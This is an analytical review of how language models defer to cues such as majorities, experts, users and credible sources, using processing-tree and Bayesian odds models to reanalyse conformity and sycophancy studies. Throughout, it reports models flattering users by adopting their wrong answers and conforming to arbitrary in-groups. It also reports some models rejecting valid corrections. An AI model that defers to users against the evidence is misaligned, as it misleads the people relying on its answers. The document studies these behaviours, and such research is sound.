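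Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024) use this task as their main example in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*. A *multinomial processing tree* is a diagram in which each fork is a step that either succeeds or fails, and each path ends in an observable response. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities along it, and a response's probability is the sum over all paths that lead to it. For example, if people store 60 percent of pairs as units and retrieve half of those, they recall 30 percent of pairs together.

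Larry Jacoby's *process dissociation*, which he introduced in 1991, uses a small tree to separate deliberate from automatic memory. In a common version, people study some words and later complete word stems. In one condition they should use a studied word if they can, and in the other they must avoid studied words. If they recollect a word with probability C, and it otherwise comes to mind automatically with probability A, then

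studied words used when allowed = C + (1 − C)A

studied words used when forbidden = (1 − C)A

C is the rate at which people use studied words when allowed minus the rate when forbidden. If those rates are 60 percent and 20 percent, C is 40 percent and A is 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 33 percent. The method works because the two processes lead to the same response in one condition and to opposite responses in the other. Similarly, reasoning and following a cue lead to the same answer when the cue is right and to different answers when it is wrong.

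Process dissociation also applies outside memory research. Payne, Lambert and Jacoby, in *Best laid plans*, used it to study how a glimpse of a Black or white face affects whether people mistake a harmless object for a weapon. *ABrox*, which presents software for comparing models, describes the tree for this task. In this tree, controlled processing comes first and produces the correct response if it succeeds. Automatic processing determines the response only if control fails.

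Experimental economists developed structural mixture models separately. In 1995 Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether studied how people at four universities updated probabilities. They assumed that each person used one rule throughout, with occasional errors, and estimated both the rules and the share of people using each. The most common was Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine prior odds with new evidence, followed by a rule that ignored the prior odds. Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström (2009) instead assumed that each choice between lotteries had some probability of following expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and otherwise followed prospect theory, in which people treat losses differently from gains. They found support for both theories.

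El-Gamal and Grether sort people into classes, so a person's repeated choices help to identify their class, much as repeated runs help to identify item classes. Harrison and Rutström can separate their classes, which are closer to answer classes, because each theory makes its own predictions about which lotteries people will choose. A tree for deference needs equally definite predictions about right and wrong cues.

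### Whether reasoning or following comes first

A *follow-first* tree, in which following pre-empts reasoning, is the two-class mixture drawn as a tree, with λ as the chance of following.

In a *reason-first* tree, the model reasons successfully with probability R and gives the right answer whatever the cue favours. If its reasoning fails, it follows the cue with probability F. If it does neither, it guesses, and is right with probability g. "Reasoning" here includes simply recalling the answer. The paths that end in the right answer add up to:

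neutral accuracy = R + (1 − R)g

accuracy with a right cue = R + (1 − R)F + (1 − R)(1 − F)g

accuracy with a wrong cue = R + (1 − R)(1 − F)g

The last two differ by (1 − R)F, the share of answers that follow the cue. In the follow-first tree, the same subtraction gives λ. An experimenter can therefore estimate how often the model follows the cue without knowing which tree is correct, as long as the model follows right and wrong cues equally often.

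The order still affects how much harm a wrong cue does. Suppose R is 50 percent, F is 40 percent and g is 20 percent. The table compares this model with a follow-first model with the same neutral accuracy and following share.

| Tree | Neutral accuracy (%) | With a right cue (%) | With a wrong cue (%) | Following share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-first | 60 | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| Reason-first | 60 | 76 | 56 | 20 |

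A wrong cue lowers the follow-first model's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the reason-first model's by only 4. Both models follow the cue on a fifth of questions. In the reason-first model, the cue replaces only guesses, a fifth of which would have been right. In the follow-first model, it replaces both reasoned answers and guesses, and 60 percent of the replaced answers would have been right.

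The order also determines whether better reasoning would reduce deference. If R rose from 50 to 80 percent, the following share would fall from 20 to 8 percent in the reason-first model. In the follow-first model, it would stay at 20 percent whatever the value of R.

Some of the evidence from hard questions favours the reason-first order. Suppose F is 50 percent and g is 20 percent on every question, but R is 80 percent on easy questions and 10 percent on hard ones. On easy questions, guesses make up about 5 percent of the right answers, so a wrong cue removes about 2 percent of all right answers. On hard questions, guesses make up 64 percent, and the cue removes 32 percent. The follow-first tree with a constant λ implies the same loss on both. In Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, the models gave up right answers about four times as often on hard English questions as on easy ones. The follow-first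 tree could also produce this difference, but only if λ rose with difficulty.

### Testing the trees on the audit's figures

A wrong cue lowers accuracy only when the model follows it and would otherwise have been right. Dividing the loss by the following share therefore gives the accuracy that the followed answers would have had without the cue:

(neutral accuracy − accuracy with a wrong cue) ÷ (accuracy with a right cue − accuracy with a wrong cue)

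This ratio should equal neutral accuracy in the follow-first tree and g in the reason-first tree. Ravikiran and Vohra did not fit either tree, but their pooled accuracies are enough to calculate the ratio. The neutral baseline is again the filler prompt, which had 49.9 percent accuracy.

| Quantity | Majority cue | Expert cue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to a wrong cue (points) | 5.3 | 19.9 |
| Following share (%) | 29.2 | 54.9 |
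| Ratio, or g in the reason-first tree | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| R implied by g (%) | 39 | 21 |
| F implied by R (%) | 48 | 70 |

The earlier comparison of right and wrong cues ruled out the follow-first tree with a constant λ, which would require a ratio of about 0.50 for both the majority and expert cues. The reason-first tree allows a lower ratio, but it must be the same for both cues, because g is the chance of guessing correctly after the model has neither reasoned successfully nor followed anyone. The source of the cue should affect only F, but when an expert replaces the majority, g doubles and R falls by almost half.

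A test like this needs more measurements than unknowns. *Multinomial tree models for assessing the status of the reference*, which applies processing trees to diagnostic tools, defines the *degrees of freedom* as the number of independent data categories minus the number of estimated parameters. With one cue, the reason-first tree has three accuracies and three unknowns (R, F and g), so it has no degrees of freedom. It would fit the majority figures perfectly, and the expert figures too if we fitted them separately. Fitting both cues together gives five accuracies and four unknowns, since only F can differ between the cues. The one remaining degree of freedom comes from requiring g to be the same for both cues.

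Small errors in the baseline can't explain why the two values of g disagree. They would agree only if accuracy without a cue were about 61 percent, 11 points higher than Ravikiran and Vohra measured. Counting unusable answers as wrong changes the values to 0.13 and 0.33, which are no closer together.

The usual test, G², finds the parameters that best fit the observed counts and measures the remaining discrepancy. It assumes independent observations, but the audit used the same questions and the same four models for every cue, so a G² test on its totals would overstate the precision of the data. Comparing the two values of g avoids a misleading significance level.

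### How a true tree can fail on pooled data

Rejecting the tree means at least one of its assumptions is false for these data. It may be the assumption that all questions have the same R, F and g, in which case the order of the steps could still be correct.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the reason-first tree exactly describes how a model answers. The model always solves 20 of them. Another 40 are obscure, and its guesses on them are right 10 percent of the time. It half-knows the answers to the last 40, and its guesses on them are right half the time. A majority cue sways it on 80 percent of the obscure questions but only 20 percent of the half-known ones. An expert cue sways it on 80 percent of each group.

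| Quantity | Majority cue | Expert cue |
|---|---|---|
| Followed on obscure questions | 32 | 32 |
| Followed on half-known questions | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong cue (points) | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| Following share (%) | 40 | 64 |
| Apparent g | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The chance of guessing any particular question correctly is the same for both cues. But the calculation gives more weight to questions on which the model follows the cue more often, and the model follows the expert on more of the questions it half knows. An analyst who pooled the results across questions would therefore reject the tree, even though it holds for each one. The estimated following shares would still be correct.

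Erdfelder and colleagues worked out when data can safely be pooled across people whose parameters differ. If a tree holds for each person, it also holds for the pooled data, with average parameter values, provided that no parameter appears more than once on a path and that parameters sharing a path vary independently. The same algebra applies to pooling across questions. The reason-first tree meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because a question that a model can't solve may also be one on which it guesses badly and readily accepts help.

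The size of the error depends on how widely the parameters vary. For two parameters with the same standard deviation, pooling changes the probability of a path through both by their correlation times the square of that standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which Erdfelder and colleagues consider a realistic maximum for people, the change is about one percentage point. But Hu and Qu's results suggested that models follow repeated assertions on almost every draw for some questions. A parameter that is 1 on half the questions and 0 on the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5. For two such parameters with the same correlation of 0.5, the change would be 12.5 percentage points.

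Significance tests can go wrong even sooner. In one of Erdfelder and colleagues' simulations, 100 people each studied 20 word pairs and 20 single words, and the chance of recalling a single word had a standard deviation of 0.20 between people. The pooled G² test rejected the true model more than half the time, instead of the expected 5 percent. Erdfelder and colleagues suggest testing each person separately and adding up the results, provided each person gives enough responses. An experimenter could likewise test each question separately by running every prompt many times. The audit's single answers and pooled accuracies don't allow this.

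Variation between questions can't explain everything in the audit, though, because the models also followed right cues more often than wrong ones. We can allow for this by giving the tree separate values of F for right and wrong cues. If each question has ten options and wrong guesses are spread evenly, the estimated following share is then about 22 percent for a wrong majority cue and 32 percent for a right one. For the expert cue, the estimates are 50 and 58 percent. However, g is still 0.24 for the majority and 0.40 for the expert, so this change alone doesn't make the tree fit.

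Gemma answered 59.4 percent of the neutral prompts correctly, but changed 66 percent of those answers when an expert favoured a wrong option. In a reason-first tree, every answer that changed must have been a guess. Gemma could then have reasoned successfully on at most 20 percent of questions, and its guesses on the rest must have been right about half the time. Blind guessing among ten options would be right a tenth of the time. Either many of these "guesses" drew on partial knowledge, or the expert cue displaced answers that Gemma had been able to work out, in which case following sometimes came before reasoning.

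### Separating reasoning from a preference for positions

An early attempt to fit a mixture of this kind to a language model used the position of the right answer instead of another person's opinion. In *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, Radha and Goktas (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the 198 four-option science questions of the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. They ran each question 100 times, moved the right answer between positions, and asked for an immediate answer without written reasoning. The model was right about 42.9 percent of the time when the right answer was always option A, and 23.5 percent when it was always D.

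They divided the answers to each question into reasoning (R), memorisation (M) and guessing (G). By memorisation they meant an attachment to one position, not recall of a fact. A fact that the model had memorised would count as reasoning, because moving the options wouldn't affect it. They assumed that reasoning always succeeds and that guesses are right a quarter of the time, so

accuracy with the right answer in the favoured position = M + R + G/4

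accuracy with the right answer elsewhere = M/4 + R + G/4

In Radha and Goktas's worked example, these accuracies are 0.80 and 0.45. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M = 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or 47 percent. Since the three shares add up to 1, the second equation reduces to R = (0.45 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 26.7 percent. Radha and Goktas give 26 percent because they round M first. Guessing accounts for the remaining 27 percent.

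The assumption of perfect reasoning determines how the model divides the answers between reasoning and guessing. If reasoning were right only 80 percent of the time, its share would have to be larger to produce the same accuracies:

| Success rate of reasoning (%) | Reasoning (%) | Memorisation (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| 80 | 36.4 | 46.7 | 17.0 |
| 62.5 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 0 |

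All three rows reproduce accuracies of 0.80 and 0.45 exactly, so the data can't show which row is right. Radha and Goktas describe perfect reasoning as an ideal baseline, not a claim about real models. But this assumption also makes the shares identifiable. Without it, their two accuracies would fit any reasoning share between 26.7 and 53.3 percent.

The M/4 term is also doubtful, because it implies that a model that favours option A will choose at random when the right answer is somewhere else. A model that chose by position alone would still choose A. If we replace M/4 with zero, the shares become 38 percent reasoning, 35 percent memorisation and 27 percent guessing. Moving the right answer then works like switching between a right and a wrong cue, and the difference in accuracy is the share of answers that follow the position.

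Even assuming perfect reasoning, the fit cannot be tested, because estimating the two free shares uses both accuracies (the third share follows from the total). Radha and Goktas present a comparison of expected and observed accuracy as validation, but they calculated the expected accuracy from shares derived from the observed accuracy. The two should therefore agree, as they do closely for most questions, whether the model reasons, memorises or guesses.

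The exceptions were questions with average accuracy below about 40 percent, especially those with almost no estimated reasoning. The formula gives a negative share of reasoning whenever accuracy outside the favoured position is below 25 percent, which can happen only if average accuracy is below 44 percent. If Radha and Goktas replaced negative shares with zero, that would explain the pattern. They also found a correlation of 0.91 between a question's share of reasoning and its accuracy, and took this as evidence that reliable answers come from reasoning. But their formula for reasoning is accuracy outside the favoured position, corrected for guessing, so the correlation would be high whether or not reliable answers come from reasoning.

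Research on the *recognition heuristic* shows how additional measurements can make a model testable. People who use this heuristic to judge which of two cities is larger choose the one whose name they recognise. *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use* describes the r-model, a processing tree that Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl developed for this heuristic. The r-model has four parameters, which are how often people follow recognition, how often the recognised city is the larger one, how often people's knowledge is right and how often their guesses are right. The accuracy of knowledge is estimated from pairs in which people recognise both cities, and the accuracy of guesses from pairs in which they recognise neither. The eight kinds of response, spread over three kinds of pair, provide five independent frequencies for the four parameters, leaving one degree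 of freedom to test the model.

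## Copying a cue or weighing it as evidence

The mixtures and trees so far assume that a model that follows a cue copies it, giving the cued option whatever it would have answered otherwise. But a model could also treat the cue as evidence. The cue would then make the model much more likely to give an answer it already found plausible, but hardly more likely to give one it found absurd.

### A cue that multiplies the odds

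The odds of an option are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a friend answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. The friend is nine times as likely to say "yes" when "yes" is right as when it is wrong, so by Bayes' rule, hearing "yes" should multiply the odds of "yes" by nine. This multiplier is the cue's *odds factor*, k. A source no better than chance has a factor of 1, and evidence against an option has a factor below 1.

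Suppose a model gives option A in 10 percent of neutral runs, B in 60 percent and C in 30 percent, and a cue with a factor of 9 favours A. If the model weighs the cue as evidence, the odds of A rise from 10:90 to 90:90, so its probability becomes 50 percent. The cue contains no information about whether B is better than C, so B and C keep their 2:1 ratio, at 33 and 17 percent. A model that copied the cue on 44 percent of runs and otherwise answered as before would produce the same three percentages.

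In general, weighing the cue gives

P1 = kP0 ÷ (1 − P0 + kP0)

and divides the probability of every other option by 1 − P0 + kP0. Copying multiplies those probabilities by 1 − λ. For any factor above 1, one value of λ therefore gives identical results:

apparent λ = (k − 1)P0 ÷ (1 + (k − 1)P0)

Running a single question, however many times, cannot show whether a model copies a cue or weighs it as evidence. If the other options are all chosen less often by the same proportion, the result is equally consistent with the mixture Mytsyk and colleagues assume and with a model that never copies.

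Comparing questions can separate them, because the apparent λ depends on how often the model chose the cued option in the first place. With a factor of 9:

| Cued option in neutral runs (%) | Cued option in cued runs (%) | Apparent following share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 80 |
| 10 | 50 | 44 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |

Copying at a constant rate would put the same number in every row of the last column.

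Weighing cues as evidence could also explain why models seemed to follow right cues more than wrong ones. When a model answers correctly without a cue, a wrong option picked at random might have had a 5 percent chance. When it answers wrongly, the right option may have been a close second, at 25 percent. If a cue multiplies the odds of its option by 9, the apparent following share is 29 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second, although the model gave both cues the same weight.

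*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the view that models weigh a cue as evidence. At equal error rates, models adopted a source's errors more often when those errors matched wrong answers the models already found plausible. Hu and Qu's six small models are a counterexample, because they gave up right answers for a random wrong option almost as often as for the most probable wrong one. But their prompts repeated the claim six times, and if a cue multiplies an option's probability by a large enough factor, almost any option will win.

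The formula assumes that the model gives each answer with a probability equal to its estimate that the answer is right. *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching* (Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja, 2011) makes the same assumption about animals in groups. In its model, each animal combines its own information with the choices of others, then picks an option with a probability equal to its estimate that the option is best. The assumption fails under greedy decoding, where the model always gives its most probable answer. With a factor of 9, the model would always switch if the cued option had been more than a ninth as probable as its first choice, and otherwise never. A model that weighed every cue in the same way would then appear to defer on some questions and reason independently on others.

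### Testing both accounts on word choices

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports an experiment that allows this comparison. Six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filled in a missing word in each of ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. One sentence was about a surgeon who stayed ___ through a long operation. GPT-6 Luna usually answered "calm" and sometimes "composed". Another model then supplied words that Luna had never given: "collected" (near in meaning), "steady" (somewhat similar) and "hysterical" (distant).

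The models then answered multiple-choice questions, each with two of these words and two distant fillers. They answered every question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten invented participants. The participants all chose the word of the pair that the model had chosen less often when alone.

With ten participants, seeing the group's word made the models 49 percentage points more likely to choose it if they had already given that word in answer to the open question. When the choice was between the model's usual word and one it had never given, the increase was 30 points if the new word was close to the usual one, 24 if it was somewhat similar and 0 if it was distant. A model that copied the group on a fixed share of runs would have chosen distant words about as readily as close ones.

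The published per-question results allow a closer test, and GPT-6 Luna is useful for this because many of its words started at intermediate rates. The table covers its 37 questions without a distant word in the pair, with ten participants. The "following share" is the shift divided by 1 − P0. The factor of 10 is a round number that roughly fits the first three rows, and 47 percent is the average following share over all 37 questions.

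| Group's word when alone (%) | Questions | Apparent following share (%) | With a constant factor of 10 (%) | With constant copying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50 | 8 | 76 | 77 | 47 |
| 18–28 | 7 | 66 | 69 | 47 |
| 7–14 | 7 | 58 | 51 | 47 |
| 0–3 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 47 |

The averages look much more like weighing than copying, except in the last row. A word that never appears in 100 runs could have a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and multiplying its odds by 10 would raise that to about 24 percent. But Luna never chose "self-conscious" over "shy" when it ran alone, and chose it in 58 percent of runs with the group. Three other words rose from zero to more than 30 percent.

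The factor also varies widely within a model. GPT-6 Sol never chose "unease" over "anxiety" when alone and always did after ten participants had chosen it. Even if the true rates were 3 and 97 percent, the odds would have risen about a thousandfold. On another question, ten participants raised its rate of choosing "unrestrained" only from 23 to 44 percent, which multiplied the odds by 2.6. On one question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the group, choosing "deserted" over "empty" 43 percent of the time alone but only 2 percent after ten participants had chosen "deserted". Neither copying the group nor treating its choice as evidence for that answer can produce this drop.

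So a constant factor also fails, though by less than constant copying does. Either account would fit any result if each question could have its own factor or its own λ. A third possibility is that a model copies whenever the suggested word seems acceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to do this. With ten participants, words that started at 3 percent and at 41 percent all ended at 99 or 100 percent, while distant words stayed near zero. However, a very large factor would produce the same pattern. Weak cues are better for distinguishing the accounts because their effects can still differ between questions.

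Rajasekaran and Vasileiou liken movement towards words a model had already given to informational influence, and movement towards new words to normative influence, but they use these terms only as labels. The smaller shift towards new words can be explained without a second kind of influence, because multiplying the odds of an answer by the same factor changes its probability less when the answer is rare. The task is also unusual in that several words fit each blank, so a model loses little by accepting someone else's suggestion.

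### Group size and shared sources

If participants answer independently, their odds factors multiply. If each is right 70 percent of the time on a two-option question, one participant's answer has a factor of 2.3, and ten matching answers have a combined factor of nearly 5,000. The last row below allows a 20 percent chance that the participants all repeated one person's answer instead of working independently.

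| Matching answers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor if certainly independent | 2.3 | 5.4 | 69 | 4,784 |
| Factor with a 20% chance of copying | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Ten matching answers are weaker evidence than five when people may have copied each other. Ten people who are each right 70 percent of the time would rarely all agree if they worked separately, so their agreement suggests that they copied.

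Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that the average shift grew up to five participants and then changed by less than 3 points. In GPT-6 Sol, the shift fell between five and ten participants for every type of question that showed a substantial shift. Sol never chose "indiscriminate" over "wanton" when alone, but it did so in 64 percent of runs with two participants and 29 percent with ten. They say this contradicts the intuition that conformity should grow with the size of the group. The pattern is consistent with weighing the answers as evidence, because a model that suspected the participants of copying one another could reasonably respond this way. It is unknown whether Sol suspected this, since the prompt gave no information about how the participants had reached their answers.

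*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models discount copied reports when the prompt identifies them as copies. Four models judged claims, some about invented people, for whom the reports in the prompt were the main evidence. Two small models accepted far more lies about these people when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three, and they ignored a note that the reports shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro used such notes and also distinguished identical reports from differently worded ones. Differences in wording could still mislead it, because differently worded reports can come from the same source.

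Measuring how much a model overcounts requires knowing the right answer for partly dependent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates that answer exactly, using invented reports with four known levels of dependence. This is possible only because the experimenter controls how the reports arise, and it sets a more demanding standard than testing whether a model ignores exact copies.

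A model that weighs evidence should also respond to the same facts in the same way, however the prompt expresses them. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) varied the number of participants who had complained about a partner and the population size (40, 200 or 1,000). When the prompt gave the number of complaints, most models responded to that number but showed no detectable response to population size. When it also gave the percentage, both model families tested took population size into account. The two descriptions were mathematically equivalent, so at least one set of responses gave the evidence the wrong weight.

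Groups of peers who disagree with each other can also help distinguish copying from weighing evidence. If every peer has the same odds factor, each peer who supports the model's answer cancels out one who opposes it. Suppose the odds of the model's own answer start at 16 to 1 and each peer doubles the odds of the answer they favour. The model will be evenly balanced when seven peers oppose it and three agree, because the four extra opponents multiply the odds against its answer by 2⁴, or 16. As more of the peers oppose it, its chance of switching will follow an S-shaped curve, whereas copying one peer at random would produce a straight line.

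*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) varied how many of ten peers agreed, from none to all, and repeated each prompt 30 times. Bito and colleagues report that it found an S-shaped response, with very different thresholds for different models. This favours weighing the peers' answers as evidence over copying a random peer. It doesn't rule out a model that follows the group whenever opposition passes some threshold, because averaging over prompts with different thresholds also produces an S-shape.

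### Who the other voices belong to

A source's identity can be evidence if it is related to accuracy. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) also tested identities that are unrelated to accuracy. They gave 12 open models questions with one right answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. When the peers were unlabelled, the models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3 percent of trials.

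In one version, Soffer and colleagues assigned the model to Group Blue without explaining what the groups were. Conformity rose to 16.4 percent when the peers were also in Group Blue and fell to 4.2 percent when they were in Group Green. An arbitrary colour should not change how much weight seven identical answers deserve. Two other versions contrasted AI peers with human peers, and the model's own family with GPT models. There might be reason to expect those groups to differ in accuracy, so these versions are less clear tests of bias.

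Soffer and colleagues then added an ally who gave the right answer. The percentages below show how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three versions:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| From the other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

The models adopted their own group's wrong answer more often when an ally from the other group gave the right answer than when there was no ally. An extra vote for the right answer should make the wrong one less likely. The increase would be reasonable only if a vote from the other group were evidence against the answer it supported, and nothing in the colour condition justified treating it that way.

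Written reasoning removed most of the effect. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason first, conformity with unlabelled peers fell to 6.7 percent. Conformity was 8.1 percent when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6 percent when it came from the other group. Neither rate differed significantly from the unlabelled result, but a small difference between the colour groups remained.

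Bito and colleagues ran a similar test with shirt colours in their vote on fruit. They described past meetings in which a large majority had backed a participant in a green shirt. A different participant, also in green, then recommended a fruit. Three of the six models followed this person more often than they followed someone in yellow, one did so less often, and two did not conform in either condition. The result is weaker than Soffer and colleagues', but again shirt colour had no bearing on which fruit would look better.

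### Sources with a stated success rate

An experimenter can also state how reliable a source is. Three conditions in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit did this, giving success rates of 20, 50 and 90 percent for a source that had chosen the wrong option. If a question has ten options and the source's mistakes are spread evenly, its odds factor is 9r ÷ (1 − r), where r is its success rate. Even a source that is right 20 percent of the time deserves some weight, because a random guess would be right only 10 percent of the time. The table gives the share of its right answers that each model changed to the source's answer.

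| | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted odds factor | 2.25 | 9 | 81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma appears to have weighed the cue as evidence, while Qwen appears to have copied it at a constant rate. Qwen may have given some weight to a source having chosen the option, but it evidently gave none to the source's record. GPT-5.4's rates also vary little with the source's record, though they are low enough that ordinary instability might account for much of them.

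Gemma's 58.6 percent could be about the right amount of deference, though it may look extreme. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of its answer and spreads its remaining doubt evenly over nine other options, giving each a probability of about 1.1 percent. Multiplying that by 81 gives the suggested option the same weight as the model's own answer, because the model and the source are equally reliable. If the model is any less sure, it should switch. Gemma answered 59.4 percent of the neutral questions correctly, so it may often have had good reason to doubt itself. Ravikiran and Vohra warn that their results do not establish excessive deference, partly because they did not measure the models' confidence.

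All four models also switched more often when "a subject expert" had chosen the option than when a source with a 90 percent success rate had (37.0 versus 20.3 percent for Claude). Trusting the expert more would be consistent only if the model believed experts were right more than 90 percent of the time on these questions, which would be a strong assumption about an expert it knew nothing else about.

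### User claims and credible sources

Shapira and colleagues compared users with other sources. They took exam questions that four models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was correct, using the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The models followed users more often than unnamed third parties, but less often than experts, reference works and lookup tools. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record.

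Shapira and colleagues then put a user and another source in the same prompt, each favouring a different wrong answer. In a second version, they swapped the two answers so that neither side always had the one the models were more likely to choose. When the models changed their answer, they adopted the more credible source's answer more often than the user's. How a claim reached the model mattered less than the source it was attributed to. If a user said that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when the tool returned it directly.

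Hiding the answer from the user had made little difference, but a model that ignored the instruction about the audience would have given the same result. Shapira and colleagues therefore added a second choice to the prompt. One option earned points only if the user would receive the reply, and the other earned a fixed number either way. They report that the models recognized who would see the reply and used this when it affected their points, though it had little effect on their factual answers.

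A low rate of following users isn't necessarily a good sign. In a further test, half of the claims corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one:

| Model | Followed the user (%) | Followed a credible source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most claims from credible sources. It accepted at most 54 percent of the corrections, and that assumes every claim it accepted was a correction. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything, so it must have adopted many wrong answers. Sonnet's odds of following a credible source were about 14 times its odds of following a user, compared with 1.4 times for Opus, so Sonnet distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of source. These ratios are based on overall rates, so they don't show how far either model changed its view on any one question.

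Instructions not to be sycophantic had the same drawback. They mentioned only users, but also made models less willing to accept credible sources. Across interventions, including some that altered the internal activity of open models, the reduction in sycophancy and the reduction in acceptance of credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They estimated which weights, the numbers a model learns in training, contributed most to sycophantic answers and least to ordinary ones. They then set 1,000 of these weights, out of billions in the model, to zero. On new questions with the same wording they had used to select the weights, Llama deferred to users 37.5 percent of the time, down from 57.4 percent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size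 had no effect, and the targeted removal left performance on unrelated tasks close to normal.

The removal also weakened responses to credible sources, although Shapira and colleagues had used no examples of these to choose the weights. They report the average change in the log-odds of the option claimed, which converts directly into an odds factor. For Llama:

| Claim | Original factor | Factor after removal |
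|---|---|---|
| User, right answer | 370 | 19 |
| User, wrong answer | 270 | 38 |
| Reliable source, right answer | 460 | 17 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 660 | 48 |

In the original model, right and wrong claims from the same speaker had fairly similar factors, as expected if the model weighs a claim as evidence. After the removal, the model responded less to right claims than to wrong ones, so the removal did not make it better at telling them apart.

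On questions with four or five options, a factor of 270 would be appropriate for a user who was right about 99 percent of the time, but a user's saying "I believe the answer is B" is little evidence of such accuracy. The corresponding factor in Qwen was about 13 million, which is too large for any plausible estimate of a user's accuracy. Qwen's answer probabilities are probably far too close to 0 and 1 to be reasonable degrees of belief, and Llama's may have the same fault to a lesser degree.

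Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a failure of a general process by which models update on what they read. The removal experiment supports a shared process, but that process could be copying, since a mechanism that repeats answers from the prompt would do so whether the answer was attributed to a user or an expert. The models' stronger response to sources with better track records is better evidence that they weigh what they read.

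### How much deference is excessive

Most of these experiments measure how much a cue influences the model. Whether that influence is excessive depends on the norm used to judge it. Atwell and colleagues' BASIL contains two such norms, which lead to different conclusions.

BASIL applies to uncertain questions, such as whether people would consider a behaviour acceptable, given the country where it happens. It compares the probabilities a model gives when it sees no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's opinion. Its first norm is that the user's opinion should carry as much weight as the third party's. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.38, and attributing it to the user multiplied them by a further 1.08, which is the only part that counts as sycophancy. For Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding factors were 0.92 and 1.87, so nearly all of its deference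 was specific to users.

The second norm is consistency with the model's own probabilities. Atwell and colleagues ask the model how likely the outcome is before it sees the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should reach:

(chance of the evidence if true × prior) ÷ (chance of the evidence if true × prior + chance of the evidence if false × (1 − prior))

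For example, with a prior of 40 percent, and evidence that has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the outcome is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false, Bayes' rule gives 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.12), or 67 percent. The *Bayesian error* is the root mean square of the differences between probabilities calculated this way and those the model outputs. BASIL compares the error with and without the user's opinion.

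The target of 67 percent includes the evidence but not the opinion, so this norm gives the user's view no weight. Whether sycophancy raises or lowers the model's error then depends on where the model started. If the model moved from 75 to 85 percent after hearing the user, its error grew from 8 points to 18. If it moved from 50 to 60 percent, its error shrank from 17 points to 7, although the user had the same influence. Atwell and colleagues describe such improvements as right for the wrong reason.

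Their results follow this pattern. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion reduced the overall error by only 1.2 points. The error rose by 9.7 points where the model had already gone too far and fell by 10.4 where it had not gone far enough. The rise is partly arithmetic, because a model that is already too high must end up further away if it moves higher. The small overall change therefore doesn't mean that the user had little influence.

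Botas and colleagues also use a norm of zero, meaning that the model should not shift toward the user's stated belief at all, because they try to make that belief uninformative. On one version of their score, Claude Sonnet 4.6's support for a claim shifted 12 percent as far as the user's belief did, and Grok 4.1 Fast's shifted 84 percent as far. The score measures excess deference only if the user's belief provides no evidence about the claim.

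| Comparison | Norm |
|---|---|
| Answers alone and with a group (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou) | None |
| Sources with different success rates (Ravikiran and Vohra) | None stated, though better sources should have more influence |
| Groups with arbitrary colours (Soffer and colleagues) | The colour should have no influence |
| Users and credible sources (Shapira and colleagues) | Models should reject plainly false user claims and accept reliable corrections |
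| The user and a third party (Atwell and colleagues) | Both opinions should have equal influence |
| Bayesian error (Atwell and colleagues) | Only the stated evidence should have influence |
| Users with different beliefs (Botas and colleagues) | The user's belief should have no influence |

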